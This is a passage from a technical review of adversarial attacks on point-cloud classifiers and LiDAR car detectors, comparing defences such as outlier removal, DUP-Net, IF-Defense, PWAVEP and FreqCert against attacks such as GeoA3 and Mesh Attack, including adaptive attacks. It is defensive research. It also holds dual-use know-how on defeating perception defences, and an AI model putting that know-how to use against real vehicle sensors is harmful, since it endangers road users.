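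Echo strength is a possible cause that neither group tested. The 2025 study deliberately removed it, noting that its values vary between sensors. *MOBA* (2025), which presents a backdoor attack, suggests that it can matter. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with a detector's training data so that the detector later reacts to a trigger object. In recordings of physical triggers, two earlier attacks that ignored the material's echo strength succeeded less than half the time on average, while *MOBA*, which took it into account, succeeded 92.7% of the time. An object that relies on shape alone is a different threat, but a detector that uses echo strength would still receive echo-strength data from that object.

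### Reruns, replications and newer detectors

No independent replication, successful or not, of either group's physical test seems to have appeared by October 2026. The closest thing to a replication is the rooftop attack by Tu and colleagues, which both groups recomputed in simulation.

| Source | What the rate measures | PointPillars | PointRCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues | Detected cars that disappear | 57.5% | 32.3% |
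| Zhu and colleagues | Objects that still hide a car at 15 m, after passing a digital test | 46.0% | 58.0% |
| Cheng and colleagues | Relative drop in 3D precision | 36.3% | 22.4% |

The three papers disagree on which detector is easier to fool, but they define success so differently that their results may not contradict each other. A common procedure is supposed to solve this problem.

In *SoK*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on the perception systems of self-driving cars, covering cameras, radar and LiDAR. Most of the studies used datasets or simulators, and only some included physical tests. The review recommends controlled test tracks, or set-ups that connect real hardware to a simulation, to close this gap.

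Newer detectors have had even less attention. *LiDAR-SHIELD*, a framework for robustness tests published in October 2026, still evaluates SECOND and PointPillars, which date from 2018 and 2019. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues, 2026) compares PointPillars and CenterPoint with PillarNeSt and FocalFormer3D, which it describes as recent although both first appeared in 2023. The newer pair was as vulnerable as the older pair.

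Those tests were digital, and their results may not apply to physical objects. On nuScenes, a public driving dataset, shifting the coordinates of points lowered CenterPoint's precision for cars by 65.5%. Adding points lowered it by 3.9%, and a black-box attack had no measurable effect. The most damaging of these attacks moves points freely, which an object in front of a sensor can't do. The group also found that detectors using voxels were more sensitive to such shifts than detectors using vertical columns.

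*ATLAS* (2026) tested detectors against simulated laser attacks that add or remove points in real driving sequences. Stronger detectors coped better with missing points but were more easily fooled by added ones. A rooftop object both adds points and can hide others behind it, so this result doesn't predict whether a stronger detector would be safer against it.

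## Resampling used as a defence

The kNN attack and GeoA3 lost most of their success when a program drew new points from their meshes. A defender can deliberately cause a similar loss by changing the points before they reach the classifier. Most tests of such defences report classification accuracy, the share of objects that the classifier labels correctly. A targeted attack can miss its chosen class and still cause a wrong label, so subtracting the attack success rate from 100% doesn't necessarily give the accuracy.

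### Random dropping and outlier removal

Random dropping deletes points at random and passes the rest to the classifier. *DUP-Net* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2018) deleted 500 of each cloud's 1,024 points, so each point had a 51% chance of surviving. If an attack needed ten particular points, all ten would survive only about once in 800 attempts, while the remaining 524 points would still show the object's overall shape.

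Statistical outlier removal deletes the most isolated points instead. Roboticists first used it to clean up scanner errors. For each point $x_i$, the program averages the distances to its $k$ nearest neighbours:

$$d_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{q \in \text{kNN}(x_i)} \|x_i - q\|.$$

It then computes the mean $\bar d$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of these values over the whole cloud, and keeps a point only if

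$$d_i < \bar d + \alpha\,\sigma.$$

Zhou and colleagues used $k = 2$ and $\alpha = 1.1$.

Suppose a cloud has ten points. Nine have an average neighbour distance of 0.05, and an attack has moved the tenth so that its average is 0.15. The mean of these distances is 0.06 and the standard deviation is 0.03, so the limit is $0.06 + 1.1 \times 0.03 = 0.093$, and the program deletes the tenth point. If the attack instead raises all ten points together, their distances from each other stay the same, so the program treats them as it would have before the attack.

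The rule also deletes points from untouched clouds. If the distances followed a bell curve, about 14% of them would exceed the limit. The rule can also miss added points, because points in a compact cluster floating beside the object have close neighbours.

A single limit suits ModelNet40 clouds, whose points are fairly evenly spaced. In a LiDAR scene, the spacing between points grows with distance from the sensor, so the same limit could delete a correctly scanned object because it is far away.

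### Adding points back with DUP-Net

DUP-Net removes outliers and then runs PU-Net, a neural network trained to add points along a surface. In the main tests, PU-Net doubled the number of points. Zhou and colleagues measured PointNet's accuracy with each step alone and with both together. All the attacks in their table are digital and white-box, and the attacker didn't know about the defence.

| Input | No defence | Random dropping | Outlier removal | PU-Net alone | DUP-Net |
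|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clouds | 88.3% | 83.0% | 86.5% | 87.5% | 86.3% |
| Shifted points | 0.7% | 64.7% | 81.4% | 23.9% | 84.5% |
| Added points, Hausdorff penalty | 12.7% | 58.8% | 59.8% | 17.6% | 62.7% |
| 200 important points deleted | 39.1% | 35.1% | 36.8% | 48.1% | 43.7% |

Against shifted points, outlier removal provides nearly all the protection, and PU-Net adds about three percentage points. PU-Net is more useful when the attack deletes points, since removing even more of them does harm. But Wu, Duan and colleagues (2020) point out in *IF-Defense* that PU-Net places new points close to existing ones, so it does not restore a missing part such as the nose of an airplane.

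The extra points can also reduce the accuracy of a classifier that relies on the distances between neighbouring points. When Wu and colleagues added DUP-Net to DGCNN, its accuracy on ordinary clouds fell from 91.49% to 53.54%. Using the defence against a black-box attack can therefore be worse than using no defence. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, point shifts computed for PointNet barely affected DGCNN, which still labelled 91.2% of the objects correctly. Adding DUP-Net reduced this to 40.7%.

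### Rebuilding the surface with IF-Defense

IF-Defense also starts with outlier removal, but then estimates the object's surface. A network trained on undamaged shapes summarises the whole cloud as a list of numbers $z$, and uses $z$ to estimate the probability $f(z, x)$ that any location $x$ lies inside the object. The surface is where this probability equals a chosen value $\tau$, which Wu and colleagues set at 0.2. Such a surface is called implicit because a condition defines it, rather than a list of triangles.

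One version of the defence turns this surface into a mesh and samples new points from it. Reconstruction can lose thin parts, as it can when an attacker prepares a mesh for printing. In one example, the mesh of a chair had no legs, and PointNet classified the new points as a monitor.

The other version avoids the mesh and moves the existing points to minimise

$$\sum_i L_{ce}\big(f(z, x_i), \tau\big) \;-\; \lambda \sum_i \sum_{x_j \in \text{kNN}(x_i)} \|x_i - x_j\|\, e^{-\|x_i - x_j\|^2/h^2}.$$

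The first part, a cross-entropy loss, counters movement away from the estimated surface by pulling each point onto it. The second part counters rearrangement along the surface by spreading out crowded points. With the group's setting of $h = 0.03$, it pushes neighbours apart if they are closer than about 0.02.

This version lowered PointNet's accuracy on ordinary clouds from 88.41% to 87.64%, while the mesh version lowered it to 83.95%. However, Wu and colleagues had trained the classifiers on both ordinary and restored clouds, because classifiers trained only on ordinary clouds lost up to 5% of their accuracy with the defence in place. IF-Defense therefore works best if the defender can retrain the classifier.

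### GeoA3 against outlier removal

Wen and colleagues tested the basic version of GeoA3, which penalises isolated points and changes in curvature, against outlier removal on PointNet. They deleted a fixed percentage of the most isolated points from each cloud. The next table gives the attack success rates, where lower is better for the defender.

| Points removed | Point shifts (Xiang and colleagues) | kNN attack | GeoA3 |
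|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 1.42% | 23.84% | 83.47% |
| 2% | 1.24% | 17.74% | 70.56% |
| 5% | 0.98% | 14.50% | 52.61% |
| 10% | 0.80% | 11.12% | 31.58% |
| 20% | 0.49% | 8.12% | 11.71% |

GeoA3's advantage falls from very large to small as the number of points the defender removes from a cloud rises from about ten to about 200. Its penalties prevent a few conspicuous outliers, but the attack still depends on the positions of individual points. If the rule with $\alpha = 1.1$ deletes about 14% of a cloud, GeoA3 would succeed against that rule roughly a fifth of the time.

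GeoA3's advantage comes more from its penalties than from its stronger misclassification loss. After 1% of points were removed, the success rate was 24.51% without the Hausdorff penalty and 53.85% without the curvature penalty. When Wen and colleagues used the stronger loss in the older point-shifting attack, it still succeeded only 3.21% of the time.

These tests were all digital. The comparison did not include the version of GeoA3 made for printing, and PointNet classified the 15 printed objects with no defence applied.

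### Mesh Attack against all four defences

Zhang and colleagues tested Mesh Attack against all four defences. The attack moves a mesh's vertices and samples new points at each step. The table shows PointNet's accuracy on the resulting clouds.

| Defence | Point shifts | kNN attack | Mesh Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00% | 8.51% | 4.27% |
| Random dropping | 77.47% | 57.41% | 6.54% |
| Outlier removal | 82.81% | 76.63% | 5.73% |
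| DUP-Net | 84.56% | 80.31% | 18.90% |
| IF-Defense | 86.30% | 86.95% | 65.57% |

Outlier removal almost completely undoes the point shifts but raises accuracy against Mesh Attack by only 1.5 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues explain that Mesh Attack's points come from the surface of the mesh, so hardly any are outliers. If the seat of a chair bulges by 5 cm, points sampled from the bulge are about as close together as points on a flat seat. Outlier removal uses only the distances between points, so it leaves the bulge in place. Random dropping also fails because it leaves a smaller random sample of the same altered surface.

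IF-Defense does much better because its network has learned from thousands of ordinary shapes. It can change the surface itself, replacing a bulging seat with one more like those it was trained on. But with IF-Defense, PointNet still mislabelled about a third of the Mesh Attack objects, compared with roughly an eighth of ordinary ones in the tests by Wu and colleagues.

Larger deformations reduce the benefit further. Wu and colleagues also tested LG-GAN, an attack that uses a generative network. Measured by Chamfer distance, it changed the objects about ten times as much as the point shifts did. Against this attack, the best version of IF-Defense restored accuracy to 52.10% on PointNet and only 21.38% on PointNet++.

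The difference between Mesh Attack and the older attacks is too large to come from the set-up alone, but its exact size is unreliable. Zhang and colleagues copied the older attacks' figures from the IF-Defense paper, which used different trained classifiers. They also list only the best of IF-Defense's three variants, which makes the defence look slightly stronger. However, Mesh Attack's test was harder because its points were freshly sampled from its mesh, while the older attacks' optimised points went straight into the defence.

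Results on the other classifiers show a similar pattern. With outlier removal, accuracy against Mesh Attack was 5.97% on PointNet++, 32.10% on DGCNN and 10.13% on PointConv, a network that applies convolutions to neighbouring points. With IF-Defense, it was 66.17%, 63.83% and 53.10%. Outlier removal added little on DGCNN, which classified 29.21% correctly with no defence. The 15 objects that Zhang and colleagues printed were not tested against these defences, and neither were GeoA3's prints.

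### Attacks that anticipate the defence

In most of these tests, the attacker computed a perturbation for the undefended classifier, and the defender then cleaned the perturbed point cloud. An adaptive attack takes the defence into account from the start. Zhou and colleagues expected DUP-Net to resist adaptive attacks because deleting points is an abrupt step that blocks gradients, much as Apollo's sorting of points into cells does.

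In *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks*, Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020) reproduced DUP-Net's accuracy of 84.5% against the ordinary point-shifting attack, then adapted the attack to the defence and reduced accuracy to 0.0%. The adapted attack had to change the clouds roughly twice as much, with an average displacement measure of 1.62 instead of 0.77.

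Another attack in the same paper limits how far each point can move. Even with a limit of 0.01, it reduced DUP-Net's accuracy to 5.4%. Sun and colleagues call this attack naive in the text but label a similar one adaptive in a figure caption, so it is unclear whether it took the defence into account. Small shifts spread over the whole cloud create few outliers, which could explain why DUP-Net failed.

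IF-Defense has held up better, but against a weaker attack. Wu and colleagues tested it with their own adaptive attack, which lowered PointNet's accuracy to 65.90% with the best variant of the defence and 56.60% with the mesh variant. They describe this as a worst-case test, but the attack was designed only to distort the surface that the defence's network predicts. An attack that also used the classifier's output might lower accuracy further.

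The accuracy figures in the tables apply to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence, and they probably overstate accuracy against one who does. This includes the 65.57% for IF-Defense against Mesh Attack, because Zhang and colleagues did not adapt their attack to the defence. A printed object gives the attacker less freedom than a digital cloud, since the extra displacement must be part of a printable surface, but nobody has measured how much that helps the defender.

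Sun and colleagues concluded that cleaning the input doesn't make a classifier truly robust, so they changed the classifier instead. They trained PointNet on adversarial examples and replaced its max pooling, which lets a single extreme point determine a feature, with a learned function of the sorted values. Accuracy on attacked clouds rose from 18.5% with max pooling to 47.0% with the learned function.

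### Purification and certified robustness in 2025 and 2026

Researchers often describe recent defences as purification, meaning that they remove a perturbation while keeping the object's shape. In *PWAVEP*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) link neighbouring points into a graph and look for shifts that vary sharply from one point to the next. They measure this variation by summing the squared differences between linked points' shifts, much as LiDAR-Adv's smoothness penalty does for a mesh's vertices. PWAVEP scores each point using the classifier's gradients and the point's isolation, then deletes the most suspicious 1% of points and smooths the next 9%.

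PWAVEP restored PointNet's accuracy to 80.24% against GeoA3, compared with 62.25% for outlier removal. Accuracy was lower, at 66.49%, against HiT-ADV, an attack that deforms parts of the surface. This fits the method's assumption that attacks are concentrated in sharp local variation, which reconstruction and resampling also tend to erase. A printed attack that still works after both is more likely to be a broad deformation, which leaves PWAVEP less to remove. Li and colleagues did not test Mesh Attack or printed objects, and their main experiments used attacks computed for the undefended classifier.

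Other purification methods use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise step by step. One of these, Ada3Diff, restored PointNet's accuracy to 64.34% on the same GeoA3 clouds, though Li and colleagues used their own implementation because the official code was unavailable. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), which deals mainly with images, reports that earlier evaluations overestimated how well diffusion models protect against attacks, partly because the models' randomness makes a thorough attack difficult to run.

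Researchers still test new attacks against the oldest defences. *Generating Adversarial Point Clouds Using Diffusion Model* (2025) reports that its attack outperformed others against outlier removal and the random dropping of 500 points. Because DUP-Net failed against an adaptive attack, this result is weak evidence of how the new attack would fare against a strong defence.

A certified defence proves that no perturbation within a stated limit can change the label, so its designers don't have to guess the next attack. Earlier methods for point clouds, such as PointGuard and PointCert, limit how many points the attacker may change. This doesn't suit a printed object, because scanning it replaces every point. *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (Zhou, Wang and Chen, 2025) instead limits how far each point may move. Its method, FreqCert, splits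 the cloud into overlapping groups, has the classifier label each group and takes a majority vote. It then calculates a distance $\varepsilon$ such that the vote should stay the same if no point moves farther than $\varepsilon$.

FreqCert's tests used ModelNet40 and ScanObjectNN, a dataset of scanned indoor objects, but no printed adversarial objects. Its guarantee also assumes that each point in the altered cloud corresponds to a point in the original, which isn't true of a new scan. Matching two random samples of 1,024 points from the same sphere of radius 1 would require moving some points by more than 0.1. A guarantee with an $\varepsilon$ smaller than the required shifts would not cover even a second scan of the unaltered object.
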